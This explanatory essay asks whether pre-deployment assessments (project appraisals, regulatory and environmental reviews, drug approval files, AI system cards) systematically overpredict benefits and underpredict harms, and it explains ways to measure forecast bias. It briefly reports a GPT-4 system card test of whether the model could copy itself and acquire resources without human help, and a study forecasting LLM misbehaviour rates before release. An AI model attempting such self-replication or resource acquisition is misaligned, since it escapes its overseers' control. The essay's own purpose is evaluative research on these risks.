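# Do pre-deployment risk assessments overpredict benefits and underpredict harms?

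## What do pre-deployment assessments predict, and what would systematic optimism mean?

A pre-deployment assessment is a written forecast of the benefits or harms, or both, of a project, rule, product or AI model before its release. Governments have asked for such documents for decades. The US Congress required federal agencies to write environmental reviews in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, President Reagan added benefit-cost analysis of regulations in 1981, and drug regulators in most countries require trial data before approving a new medicine. AI developers took up the practice much more recently. People who approve dams or drugs have to rely heavily on these forecasts because many of the effects appear years later. If the forecasts tend to be too optimistic, approvers will accept some proposals they would have rejected with accurate forecasts, and let others go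 ahead with too few safeguards.

Checking for systematic optimism requires comparing what assessors expected before a decision took effect (*ex ante*) with what happened afterward (*ex post*). Five kinds of document, from very different fields, allow this comparison, but they do not all forecast the same kind of thing.

### Five kinds of assessment

The appraisal of a public project is the most explicitly quantitative of the five. In Britain, civil servants write it under the rules of the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which cover any proposal that uses public money. Taxpayers fund the appraisal, and ministers or other decision makers make the decision. For a railway, the appraisers forecast costs and benefits over 60 years. They express these in pounds where they can, in other numbers where they cannot (such as how many species a scheme would harm), and in words for things like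 national security. They discount future sums, so that a £1,000 benefit five years from now counts as £842, and summarise the result in a few figures. The main ones are net present social value (benefits minus costs) and the benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by costs).

A regulatory impact assessment does the same job for a rule. In the United States, these assessments are still based on the White House's *Executive Order #12866* of 1993. The agency proposing the rule writes and pays for the analysis, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the White House reviews it, and the President settles any dispute they cannot resolve. The order's original text requires the fullest analysis for rules with an expected annual effect of $100 million or more, though agencies also publish estimates for smaller ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed new pollution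 limits for stationary gas turbines in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026). It forecast that 237 turbines would come under the rule by 2032, that 12 of them would face higher costs, and that the stricter limits would cost $19.4 million in present value at a 3% discount rate.

Environmental reviews concentrate on damage. A 2026 rule in the Federal Register restates that a US agency must write a detailed statement for a major federal action that significantly affects the environment. Where the agency can reasonably foresee no significant effect, it must write a shorter assessment. The shorter document often ends in a "finding of no significant impact", which is a forecast expressed as a rating. The law firm Mitchell Williams points out that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) imposes only procedural requirements, so an agency that has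 properly described the damage may still approve the project.

Who writes and pays for a review varies. In much of the world the developer commissions it. In the United States the agency is responsible, but a project sponsor may prepare the document itself, and since 2025 a sponsor can pay a fee for a faster review. According to *Section 112 of NEPA*, from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), paying the fee sets a deadline of 180 days for the short assessment and one year for the full statement. The fee is 125% of the anticipated cost of preparing the document (*42 U.S.C. § 4336f*).

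To get a drug approved, the manufacturer designs and pays for the trials, writes up the results and, in the United States, pays the regulator a fee to review them. The regulator's own staff examine the data before the regulator decides whether to approve the drug. The approval file contains an estimate of how much better patients did on the drug than on a placebo or a rival treatment, with a margin of uncertainty, and a table of how often they had each side effect. Doctors receive a condensed version as the drug's label.

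The AI system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, is the newest and least settled form of assessment. The developer writes the card, pays for it and normally decides whether to release the model, roles that other fields at least partly divide. The cards mostly contain test scores, rates at which the model refused harmful requests, and statements that the model did not reach some threshold of dangerous ability. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA described these documents as voluntary and very uneven in breadth and depth, and complained that readers often cannot tell obfuscation from unknowns. If a card gives no figure for a risk, the developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and not published the result.

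### Inaccuracy and bias

A forecast is what the assessor expected, and an outcome is what somebody later measured. Benefits are harder to measure because a benefit is the difference between what happened with the scheme and what would have happened without it. The UK government tells appraisers to describe what would happen without the scheme, called "business as usual", as a benchmark to help separate the scheme's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. For example, traffic in a growing town would have risen without the new road. The measured benefit therefore always includes an estimate of something nobody observed. If an appraiser is too pessimistic about business as usual, the forecast makes the scheme look better than it is, even if every figure about the scheme itself proves accurate.

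Forecasts are biased when their errors lean in one direction on average, rather than scattering around the truth. Suppose an agency forecasts that ten bridges will cost £100 million each, and five cost £70 million and five cost £130 million. Every forecast was wrong by £30 million, but the agency is unbiased because its errors average to zero. If another agency makes the same forecasts and every bridge costs £110 million, its errors are only a third as large, but it is biased because it underestimated the cost every time. A single notorious overrun is therefore weak evidence of bias, since about half of all projects will overrun even when forecasts are unbiased and their errors are symmetrical.

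It also matters whether the forecaster meant to give the most likely value or the expected value, which is the average of all possible results weighted by their probability. The Green Book defines a central estimate as the most likely value but allows appraisers to use the expected value. If a tunnel has a 60% chance of costing £100 million and a 40% chance of costing £150 million, the most likely cost is £100 million and the expected cost is £120 million. An appraiser who honestly reports the most likely cost of many such tunnels will be too low by an average of £20 million per tunnel.

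Deliberately cautious estimates can be mistaken for biased ones. A "P90" cost is one that only one in ten comparable projects exceeds, so it should be too high nine times out of ten, and an auditor who treated it as a central estimate would wrongly find pessimism. A P90 can be judged by its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If three projects in ten overrun their P90, the estimates are too low.

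Estimates can be biased in this sense whatever the motives of the people who made them. In the turbine analysis, the EPA had no cost data for the advanced combustion controls that smaller turbines could use. It substituted the cost of a catalytic system that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, and wrote that the resulting costs were probably overestimates. This bias makes the stricter limits look worse than they are.

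### Four errors, and two claims in one question

Forecasts of benefit and harm can each be too high or too low. Overpredicting benefit or underpredicting harm makes a proposal look better than it is, and the opposite errors make it look worse.

Overpredicting benefits and underpredicting harms both make a proposal look better than it is. The Green Book's definition of "optimism bias" covers costs that turn out higher than appraisers anticipated, benefits that turn out lower and work that takes longer, and it instructs appraisers to adjust for all of these. But these errors need not occur together, since assessors could exaggerate both benefits and costs. Suppose a proposal has forecast benefits of £100 million and forecast costs of £50 million, but the true figures are £80 million and £40 million. Both forecasts were 25% too high. The benefit-cost ratio is 2 on either set of figures, though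 the net gain shrinks from £50 million to £40 million. This assessor would look optimistic to someone who checked only the benefits and pessimistic to someone who checked only the costs.

Or the benefits might match the forecast while the costs reach £60 million, so the whole error is in the harm forecast. The net result alone would not distinguish these cases. Benefits and harms therefore need separate scores, each a log ratio, before anyone subtracts one score from the other to get an "optimism gap".

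What counts as a harm differs between fields, so it must be defined before any assessment is scored. Executive Order 12866 lists protecting health and the natural environment among a regulation's benefits, and businesses' compliance expenses among its costs. In an environmental review, pollution is the harm. The only consistent rule is to identify the proposal first, then count effects in its favour as benefits and effects against it as harms.

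| Assessment | Typical benefit | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Public project appraisal | Journeys made faster, floods avoided | Construction and running costs, disruption, emissions |
| Regulatory impact assessment | Illness and pollution prevented | Compliance costs |
| Environmental review | Often outside the review's main subject | Damage to air, water, wildlife and people nearby |
| Drug approval file | Improvement over placebo or a rival drug | Side effects |
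| AI system card | Useful abilities | Misuse, misbehaviour, accidents |

So an agency that overestimates the cost of a clean-air rule is being pessimistic about the rule, even if its cost figures came from an industry arguing for its own interest.

The turbine rule changes nitrogen oxide emissions in both directions, so they appear as a benefit in one part of the document and a harm in another. For some turbines, the rule tightens the limits, which reduces emissions but adds compliance costs. For one group of large, efficient turbines, it loosens the limits, which increases emissions but saves between $53.2 million and $106 million in operating costs, in present value at the 3% rate. The EPA estimates that in 2032 the tighter limits would remove 578 tons of nitrogen oxide and the looser ones would add between 282 and 563 tons.

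The same appraisal can produce different benefit-cost ratios depending on whether harms are added to costs or subtracted from benefits. A road might have £120 million of benefits, £60 million of construction costs and £20 million of damage from emissions. Adding the emissions damage to the costs gives a ratio of 120 divided by 80, or 1.5. Subtracting it from the benefits gives 100 divided by 60, or about 1.67. The net value is £40 million either way. Under the Green Book, which acknowledges this ambiguity, appraisers should explain how they handled it. An auditor who compares forecast ratios with achieved ones has to make sure that harms were classified the same way in both.

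The same AI ability can produce both benefits and harms. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. If a test understates this skill, an assessment based on that test will underpredict both the benefit, which is a pessimistic error, and the harm, which is an optimistic one.

### From a test result to a forecast

The discussion so far has assumed that assessments contain forecasts, but many contain only test results, which readers then treat as forecasts. A test result describes what happened to particular subjects under particular conditions. Using it to predict what will happen to a wider group, over some period of ordinary use, requires assuming that the subjects and conditions in the test resemble those in ordinary use.

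US drug labels carry a standard caution that rates in clinical trials may not match rates in practice. In the trials behind the US label for the cholesterol drug Lipitor, 9.7% of patients on the drug stopped taking it because of adverse reactions, against 9.5% of patients on placebo. The 9.7% describes some thousands of trial patients. A doctor who expects about one in ten patients to stop taking the drug is making a forecast that the manufacturer did not make. If a fifth of them later stopped, the trial figure would still be correct, and the error would be in the unwritten assumption that the trial rate would hold in practice.

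OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 has a similar gap. In preliminary work, outside testers found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without human help. They tested earlier versions of the model and had not fine-tuned it for the task. Their finding could be correct for those versions and still leave open what users could do with the released model and better tools. OpenAI also didn't attach a probability to the finding or say how long it should hold, so it is hard to name an event that would have shown it to be wrong.

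Predictions stated as thresholds or grades are generally hard to check. "Did not reach the threshold" and "not significant" place a quantity below a line, so a later reader can check them only if the assessor says where the line is and somebody keeps measuring the same quantity after release. Otherwise the reader can only argue about whether the damage that occurred was "significant". The EPA's prediction of 237 turbines by 2032 is specific enough to be proved wrong, provided someone counts the turbines.

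Only part of a monetary forecast can be tested against outcomes. A forecast of $50 million in health benefits multiplies a physical prediction, such as the number of illnesses avoided, by a price for each. Later measurement can correct the number of illnesses, but the price and the discount rate are conventions, which governments change. Lisa Robinson, who works on benefit-cost analysis at Harvard, records that the White House budget office finalised new guidance for these calculations in November 2023 and that the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. If a benefit shrinks because officials changed the discount rate, that is not evidence that the forecast was bad.

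Some benefits and harms now have no figure. The EPA has stopped putting a money value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. In the turbine analysis, it forecast emissions in tons and compliance costs in dollars but described the health effects only in words. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rebuts the agency's reasons point by point, arguing that they are inconsistent with the best available science and the agency's own guidelines. Some benefits of deregulation may also go unquantified. In The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, describes an October 2025 memo that lets agencies leave out figures for certain ones, such as an increase in private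 freedom.

The EPA is surely right that a point estimate can convey more confidence than the science supports, but a range would solve that problem and could still be proven wrong. Without any number, there is nothing to check against the outcome, so any later tally of forecasting errors will leave out the effect, even if it turns out to be large.

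## How can the direction and size of the error be measured?

Suppose a scheme yields £100 million of benefits. A forecast of £200 million was 100% too high and a forecast of £50 million was 50% too low, although each was wrong by a factor of two. These percentage errors average to +25%, which would suggest that the forecasters were too optimistic overall. Measuring the errors in logarithms avoids this problem because doubling and halving a number change its logarithm by the same amount in opposite directions, so the two errors cancel.

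### Log ratios and the optimism gap

The log ratio compares one forecast with one outcome:

log ratio = ln(forecast ÷ outcome)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. An accurate forecast scores 0, a forecast of twice the outcome scores +0.69, and a forecast of half the outcome scores −0.69. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, recommends this measure over the mean absolute percentage error, the one businesses use most. The mean absolute percentage error favours methods that forecast too low, because a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any percentage.

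Averaging the log ratios for benefits and harms separately gives the two halves of the optimism gap:

optimism gap = mean log ratio for benefits − mean log ratio for harms

Four invented transport schemes show how this works, with all amounts in millions of pounds.

| Scheme | Benefit: forecast / outcome | Log ratio | Harm: forecast / outcome | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 150 / 100 | +0.405 | 40 / 50 | −0.223 |
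| Bridge | 80 / 100 | −0.223 | 30 / 30 | 0 |
| Tunnel | 200 / 100 | +0.693 | 60 / 120 | −0.693 |
| Port | 90 / 90 | 0 | 50 / 25 | +0.693 |
| Mean | | +0.219 | | −0.056 |

The gap is 0.219 − (−0.056), or 0.275. Taking exponentials converts the averages back into multiples, so the typical benefit forecast was 1.24 times the outcome and the typical harm forecast was 0.95 times the outcome. The exponential of the gap is 1.32. Because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, this means that the benefit-harm ratio the appraisers forecast was typically 1.32 times the ratio the schemes achieved.

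The gap between the benefit error and the harm error is informative only alongside the two errors themselves, because it is zero when assessors overstate benefits and harms equally, and positive when they overstate both but overstate benefits more.

A mean log ratio counts each scheme equally, whatever its size, so it can differ from the error in the totals. The appraisers forecast £520 million of benefits and the schemes produced £390 million, so the forecast was 33% too high. They forecast £180 million of harm and the schemes caused £225 million, so that forecast was 20% too low, much worse than the 5% found above. The gap is due to the tunnel, which caused the most harm and had its harm understated the most. The totals are better for judging whether the public got what it was promised, but assessors' habits are easier to judge from the log ratio.

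A single extreme case can still distort a mean log ratio. *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report on models of Earth's radiation belts, recommends the median log ratio as a measure of bias.

### Forecasts stated as probabilities

If an assessor gives an accident a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been a good one, so bias can only be detected across a set of forecasts. The simplest check is "calibration-in-the-large", which *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines as the difference between the average number of predicted outcomes and the average number observed. Suppose an assessor gives each of ten harms a 10% chance, and so expects one to happen, but three do. The average probability was 20 percentage points too low. Some authors subtract the other way round,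 which reverses the sign.

The average prediction can be right even when the individual probabilities are wrong. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of tools that predict complications of surgery, describes models whose predictions are too extreme. Such a model might predict almost no risk for a group of patients in which a quarter develop the complication, and near-certainty for a group in which only three quarters do. These errors can offset each other in the average, but the underestimates are more dangerous in an assessment because approvers tend to pay least attention to harms rated close to zero. Statisticians detect the problem with a calibration slope, which falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

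Statisticians grade probability forecasts with scoring rules. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes that a harm has a 30% chance and states p can expect a score of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest when p is 0.3.

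A Brier score measures how wrong the forecasts were but not in which direction. In the example above, three harms each contribute 0.81 and seven non-events each contribute 0.01, for an average of 0.25. An alarmist who gave all ten harms a 50% chance would also score 0.25. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, sets out the algebra behind this:

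Brier score = variance of the errors + (mean forecast − mean outcome)²

Both assessors have an error variance of 0.21. One underestimated the average risk by 0.2 and the other overestimated it by 0.2, but both errors become 0.04 when squared. An auditor therefore has to publish the unsquared difference alongside the score to show the direction of the error.

Some measures of amounts also lose the direction of the error. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the misbehaviour of OpenAI models by having an unreleased model regenerate replies to past real conversations. Most of its comparisons divide the larger of the forecast and measured rates by the smaller. For one misbehaviour, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the rate measured later was 35.2, an error of 21 times. Forecasting 35.2 and measuring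 1.7 would also be an error of 21 times, though the consequences for users would be very different. The log ratio keeps the direction, since it is −3.03 here and would be +3.03 in the reverse case.

### When most forecasts are too high and none is biased

Even signed errors can mislead. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argued that unbiased forecasts could produce both observations used to support the common belief that regulators overestimate the costs of their rules. These observations were that the average ratio of forecast to outcome was above 1 and that most forecasts were too high.

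Suppose a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal chance. The expected cost is 100, so a forecast of 100 is unbiased. The ratio of forecast to outcome is 2 if the rule costs 50 and 0.67 if it costs 150. The average ratio is 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate. This happens because the ratio can become very large when the outcome is small, but can't fall below zero however large the outcome is.

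Counting overestimates does not reliably measure bias when outcomes are skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones. Costs are often skewed because analysts multiply the cost per factory by the number of factories, and both can be high at once. In one of Simpson's examples, this multiplication alone puts 59% of outcomes below the mean. In a more extreme hypothetical case, a cost has a 0.8 chance of being 50 and a 0.2 chance of being 300. The expected cost is 100, so an unbiased forecast of 100 will be too high in 80% of cases.

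The log ratio reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The unbiased forecast has a mean log ratio of +0.14 in the 50-or-150 case and +0.33 in the skewed one. Tofallis proved that a model fitted by this measure predicts the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever outcomes vary. In the skewed case the geometric mean is about 72, so a forecaster would have to predict 72 to get a mean log ratio of zero.

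Forecasts of different quantities also need different scoring methods. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price with three forecasters. A statistician always gave the true expected value, an "optimist" always said 5 and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, a measure that suits forecasts of a mean. But the pessimist had the lowest absolute error and absolute percentage error, and the optimist had the lowest error when each error was divided by the forecast. The paper concludes that anyone requesting a forecast should either name the quantity they want, such as a mean or a median, or reveal the scoring method in advance.

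The choice of measure is especially important for harms, which are often rare and large. Imagine ten dams, eight of which cause damage of 50 and two of which cause damage of 300, for a total of 1,000. If assessors forecast 80 for each dam, they will be too high in eight cases out of ten, and their mean log ratio will be +0.11. By both measures, the assessors look pessimistic. But their forecasts add up to only 800, so they underpredicted the total harm by a fifth. A small sample may also contain no large harms. If each of five dams has an independent one-in-five chance of causing serious damage, there is a 33% chance that none does.

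Skewed harms can also distort the optimism gap. If every benefit is 100 and harms follow the 50-or-300 pattern, assessors who forecast 100 for both are unbiased, but their gap is −0.33. They look pessimistic only because harms vary more than benefits.

Simpson proposed a regression test instead:

outcome = α + β × forecast + error

If forecasts are unbiased, the best-fitting line through the forecasts and outcomes should have an intercept (α) near 0 and a slope (β) near 1. Simpson fitted this line to 18 regulations and policies that had estimates of total cost from both before and after they took effect. The intercept was −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and the slope was 0.948 (standard error 0.084), not significantly different from 0 and 1. In the same data, the ratio of forecast to later estimate averages 1.94, but the forecasts add up to only 17% more than the later estimates.

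With only 18 cases, though, the test can miss a large error. Any slope between roughly 0.77 and 1.13 would fit the data, and a slope of 0.77 with no intercept would mean that costs came in 23% below forecast. In the journal version of the paper, Simpson (2014) cautions that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited, noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it.

The test can also reject forecasts that are right on average. Economists use the same regression to check inflation forecasts. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) discusses a fitted line on which forecasts below about 2.46 tended to be too low and those above it too high. Such errors can average to zero even though the slope is not 1. The paper cites Holden and Peel's point that an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are sufficient but not necessary for unbiased forecasts.

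### What spoils a comparison

All of these methods need a number from before the decision and a comparable one from afterward, and many assessments lack at least one of them. Simpson drew partly on a study of 28 regulations but could use only seven of them, because the others had no clear figures or gave only the cost per unit. The forecasts that an auditor can check may well be more accurate than the rest, because an assessor who is unsure about a harm has good reason to describe it in words rather than numbers.

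Outcome data are often missing as well. Nicolaisen and Driscoll, in *Ex-post evaluations of demand forecast accuracy*, attribute the scarcity of follow-up studies in transport to the difficulty of getting data. Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, had better data because banks such as the World Bank must publish a review of each project they finance, but many reviews omitted traffic growth or delays. Parra López planned to check whether these gaps would skew the results by comparing the World Bank's performance ratings for projects with data against its ratings for all projects. If the projects with missing data had lower ratings, the remaining sample would be too favourable.

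A follow-up can end too early to measure the full outcome. The development banks recalculate a project's rate of return about a year after construction ends. By then they know what a road cost and how late it opened, but they still have to forecast most of its lifetime traffic. For AI models the follow-up may be far shorter. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour from 7 to 21 days after release. They found that, for the median category, rates varied more within the life of one model than from one model to the next, so measuring over a different two weeks could have given a different error.

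A wrong business-as-usual forecast can be enough to make a benefit forecast wrong. Suppose planners forecast that a journey would take 20 minutes without a new road and 12 minutes with it, a saving of 8 minutes. The road opens and the journey takes 12 minutes. If it would have taken 15 minutes without the road, the real saving is 3 minutes and the log ratio is +0.98, even though the forecast for the journey with the road, the only one that anyone can check directly, was correct. Nicolaisen and Næss (2015), in *Roads to nowhere*, noted that earlier studies of travel forecasts had examined only the case in which the road gets built.

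Some forecasts turn out wrong because people acted on them. If an environmental review predicts that a dam will kill 1,000 fish a year, and the developer responds by adding a fish ladder, a later count of 200 deaths a year would not show that the reviewer was too pessimistic. That count should be compared with a forecast that assumed the ladder, if the reviewer made one. Similarly, Simpson notes that agencies often estimate the cost of a draft rule that is stricter than the version they adopt. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows mathematically that when a forecast influences the outcome, the best forecast can be biased. In that situation, failing the regression test does not prove that the forecaster was careless or dishonest.

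Projects can also change after they are appraised. Parra López found that major redesigns had invalidated some comparisons, and that some borrowers had spent leftover money repairing nearby roads that the original appraisal did not cover.

Nobody can observe the outcomes of rejected proposals, so the record contains only proposals whose forecasts were good enough to win approval. This selection effect can make forecasts look optimistic even if the assessors were unbiased across all proposals.

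When the outcome is zero, the ratio of forecast to outcome is undefined. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI models' predictions of how many students completed various degree programmes with the true numbers, which were zero in 209 of 608 cases. The study adds 1 to both forecast and outcome before taking the logarithm. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K cases in N replies with (K + ½) ÷ (N + 1). Both methods give a usable number, but the size of the error depends partly on the method. Suppose a developer forecasts one case per 100,000 replies and then finds none. With Jeffreys smoothing, the log ratio is about +1.4 if 200,000 replies were checked and about +2.6 if 700,000 were. An auditor should therefore check whether the conclusion holds under a different adjustment.

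The error is even harder to measure for harms that nobody forecast. The forecast is missing or effectively zero, so these harms have no log ratio and are left out of the average, even though they are the clearest cases of underprediction. Williams and colleagues dealt with this by searching separately for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search of about 700,000 conversations would catch any new type that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for up to ten new types, they had at least a 95% chance of catching every type that occurs at least once in 35,000 replies. They found no new types in the model they were testing. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is far rarer than that, and would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of a million conversations.

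### A fair test

A fair test would start from a list of assessments, whereas most studies start from whatever follow-ups exist. The auditor would take every assessment of one type from a given period, or a random sample of them, then report how many contained predictions that could be checked and how many of those had outcome data. Simpson describes the 18 cases as a convenience sample and suspects that analysts had studied them more carefully than most rules.

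Before looking at any outcomes, the auditor would record which effects count as benefits and harms, what would have happened without the proposal, and when and how to measure the result. The auditor would also record whether each forecast was a mean, a most likely value or a cautious upper estimate. Williams and colleagues show why it helps to register such choices publicly. They filed forecasts before the model's release, filed improved ones afterward but before seeing the outcomes, and later corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against. Because they published all three versions, readers can judge the changes that moved the p-value for their method's advantage over an older kind of safety test from 0.13 to 0.006 and then to 0.047.

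The auditor should count each proposal as one case. Parra López found that sections of road within the same project had strongly correlated returns, and averaged them so that projects with many sections would not dominate. The auditor would then report the mean and median log ratios for benefits and for harms, the optimism gap, and the ratios of total forecast to total outcome. For probability forecasts, the auditor should separately compare the average probability with the observed frequency. Where harms share a unit, such as pounds or deaths, the totals can include harms that no one forecast. These add zero to the forecast total and their full amount to the outcome total.

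Parra López argues that the decisive test is to compare forecast and achieved returns, because a return combines errors in cost, delay and traffic into one measure of whether a project was worthwhile. This is a sensible way to judge the decision to build, but it cannot show separately whether the assessment overpredicted benefits and whether it underpredicted harms.

An auditor could answer yes to the whole question only if the average log ratio were reliably above zero for benefits and reliably below zero for harms, and the totals agreed. If the log ratios and totals disagree and the assessors were forecasting means, the totals deserve more weight. If log ratios vary as much as they do in Simpson's 18 cases, an auditor would need about 330 independent cases to estimate the average to within 10%.

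## Do appraisals of public projects promise too much?

Auditors usually have too few cases, but this problem is less severe for public works. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) compared forecasts with outcomes for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, with data from 1927 to 2013. No statistical agency collects such figures, so they and their associates spent more than 20 years assembling them from accounts, audits, procurement records and other researchers' studies.

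Their forecasts are the ones sponsors had when they decided to build. The cost outcome is the final construction cost, adjusted for inflation. The benefit outcome is normally what the project delivered in its first year, in the planners' chosen unit, such as passengers on a railway. Each ratio is the outcome divided by the forecast, the reverse of the order in the log ratio, so a cost ratio of 1.40 means that projects cost 40% more than forecast.

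The average cost ratio was 1.39 and the average benefit ratio was 0.94, so costs were much further from the forecasts than benefits were. The last column below applies each type's averages to a project with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.5.

| Project type | Cost: actual ÷ forecast (projects) | Benefit: actual ÷ forecast (projects) | A forecast ratio of 1.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 1.24 (869) | 0.96 (532) | 1.16 |
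| Buildings | 1.36 (24) | 0.99 (20) | 1.09 |
| Bridges | 1.32 (49) | 0.96 (26) | 1.09 |
| Power plants | 1.36 (100) | 0.94 (23) | 1.04 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 (48) | 0.81 (23) | 0.89 |
| Rail | 1.40 (264) | 0.66 (74) | 0.71 |
| Dams | 1.96 (243) | 0.89 (84) | 0.68 |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 (6) | 0.42 (4) | 0.45 |

A railway forecast to return £1.50 for every £1 spent would return 71p (1.5 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40), while a road with the same forecast would still return more than it cost.

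Flyvbjerg and Bester write that appraisals typically overstate benefit-cost ratios by between 50% and 200%. The overstatement calculated from their averages ranges from 29% for roads to 236% for bus rapid transit, which has very few cases. The figure for roads is well below 50%, even though roads make up more than half of the cost data and two thirds of the benefit data.

The paper tests for bias with a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether the ratios are spread symmetrically around 1. Cost ratios failed the test in all eight categories. Benefit ratios failed it for roads, rail, dams and tunnels, but not for the other four, where the samples were small. Skewed outcomes can fail a test of symmetry even when forecasts are right on average, so the averages are better evidence. Because each ratio divides the outcome by the forecast, unbiased forecasts of expected cost should give an average of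 1, and the actual average of 1.39 is well above that. A few enormous overruns contribute to this average, though, and the paper doesn't give medians.

### From cost overruns to bad investments

Only 327 of the 2,062 projects have data on both costs and benefits, so most of the table combines the costs of one set of projects with the benefits of another. Flyvbjerg and Bester repeated their tests on the 327 and got similar results. They also found that extra benefits did not make up for extra costs in 80% of investments. One exception was Denmark's Great Belt toll bridge, which cost 45% more than forecast but had benefits 90% higher than forecast.

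The calculation also treats construction as the only cost. Suppose a railway has forecast benefits of £150 million, construction costs of £60 million and lifetime running costs of £40 million, so its forecast ratio of benefits to costs is 1.5. If construction costs rise by 40%, benefits fall by 34% and running costs match the forecast, the ratio becomes 99 ÷ 124, or 0.80 rather than 0.71. If running costs also overran by 40%, the ratio would be 0.71, but the data do not include running costs.

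Using the first year to represent a project's whole life could be unfair to projects that attract users slowly. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that projects with a weak first year tend to stay below forecast. Their example is the Channel Tunnel, where passenger numbers were still 45% of the opening-year forecast more than five years after it opened.

The paper goes too far when it calls these appraisals "worse than worthless". It measures how far costs and benefits departed from the forecasts, but not how large the benefits were relative to the costs. With average errors, a railway with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 2.5 would end up at 1.18 and still be worth building, while one with a forecast ratio of 1.5 would be a bad investment. The paper doesn't report the projects' forecast ratios, so we can't tell from it how many should have been rejected.

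### Traffic forecasts

The accuracy of rail and road forecasts differs much more for benefits than for costs. An earlier study from the same research programme, *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005), examined traffic on 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, by an average of 106%, so a typical line carried fewer than half of the expected passengers. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, some too high and others too low, and actual traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast.

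In the larger 2021 sample, road use was 4% lower than forecast. The average error for roads is small enough that its direction depends on which projects are sampled. Rail forecasts, however, were much too high in both studies.

Traffic is also an imperfect measure of a road's benefits. If more drivers use a new road than planners expected, the benefit ratio goes up. But congestion may reduce the time each driver saves, so the actual benefit could be smaller than forecast.

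Some errors in traffic forecasts come from economic forecasts, because road appraisals usually assume that traffic will grow at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of national income. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (2010), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in World Bank Projects*, checked the growth forecasts in 59 of the Bank's country strategies. In the 51 cases where forecast and actual growth were both positive, forecast growth averaged 5.2% and actual growth averaged 5.0%. But forecasters almost never predicted a recession. In seven other cases, the Bank had forecast average growth of 4.3% and the economies shrank by an average of 4.6%.

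### Rates of return at the World Bank

The World Bank's records allow a broader test, because its staff calculate an economic rate of return for many projects before approval and again at completion. This is the discount rate at which a project's benefits would equal its costs. *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice* (Pohl and Mihaljek, 1992) compares the two figures for 1,015 projects with completion reports from 1974 to 1987. The average return fell from 22% at appraisal to 16% at completion, and the median fell from 18% to 14%.

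An average of 16% is still above the 10% that the Bank normally required. But a quarter of the projects fell below 10%, and 8% of them had a return of zero or less. The most extreme forecast was a 158% return for a seed project in India, whose return was re-estimated at 11%.

The best-fitting line through the data was:

re-estimated return = 5.88 + 0.44 × appraised return

The expected return was therefore about 10% for a project appraised at 10%, but only 19% for one appraised at 30%. Higher forecasts tended to overstate returns by more, as would happen if unusually high forecasts often contain errors in the project's favour. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013) shows that the selection effect alone can produce such shortfalls. The appraised return explained only 19% of the variation in re-estimated returns, so the forecasts were imprecise as well as too high.

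Construction costs do not seem to have caused the shortfall. The projects cost 22% more than forecast in dollars, but Pohl and Mihaljek attribute this to unexpected inflation. They estimate that real costs averaged 6% below the forecasts, which included allowances for unexpected expenses. This estimate is rough, since they had to reconstruct the Bank's older inflation forecasts, and some projects probably cost less because borrowers dropped parts of them. Projects also took six years to complete instead of four. A 1989 review by the Bank's evaluators attributed two thirds of the gap in returns to disappointing benefits and one third to delays.

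Flyvbjerg and Bester found the larger error in costs, while the World Bank's records show a larger error in benefits. The mix of projects may explain part of the difference. About 40% of Pohl and Mihaljek's projects were in agriculture, which Flyvbjerg and Bester's sample does not cover. The returns on agricultural projects depended on crop prices and government policy as well as construction. In East Africa, 37% of the agricultural projects had returns of zero or less.

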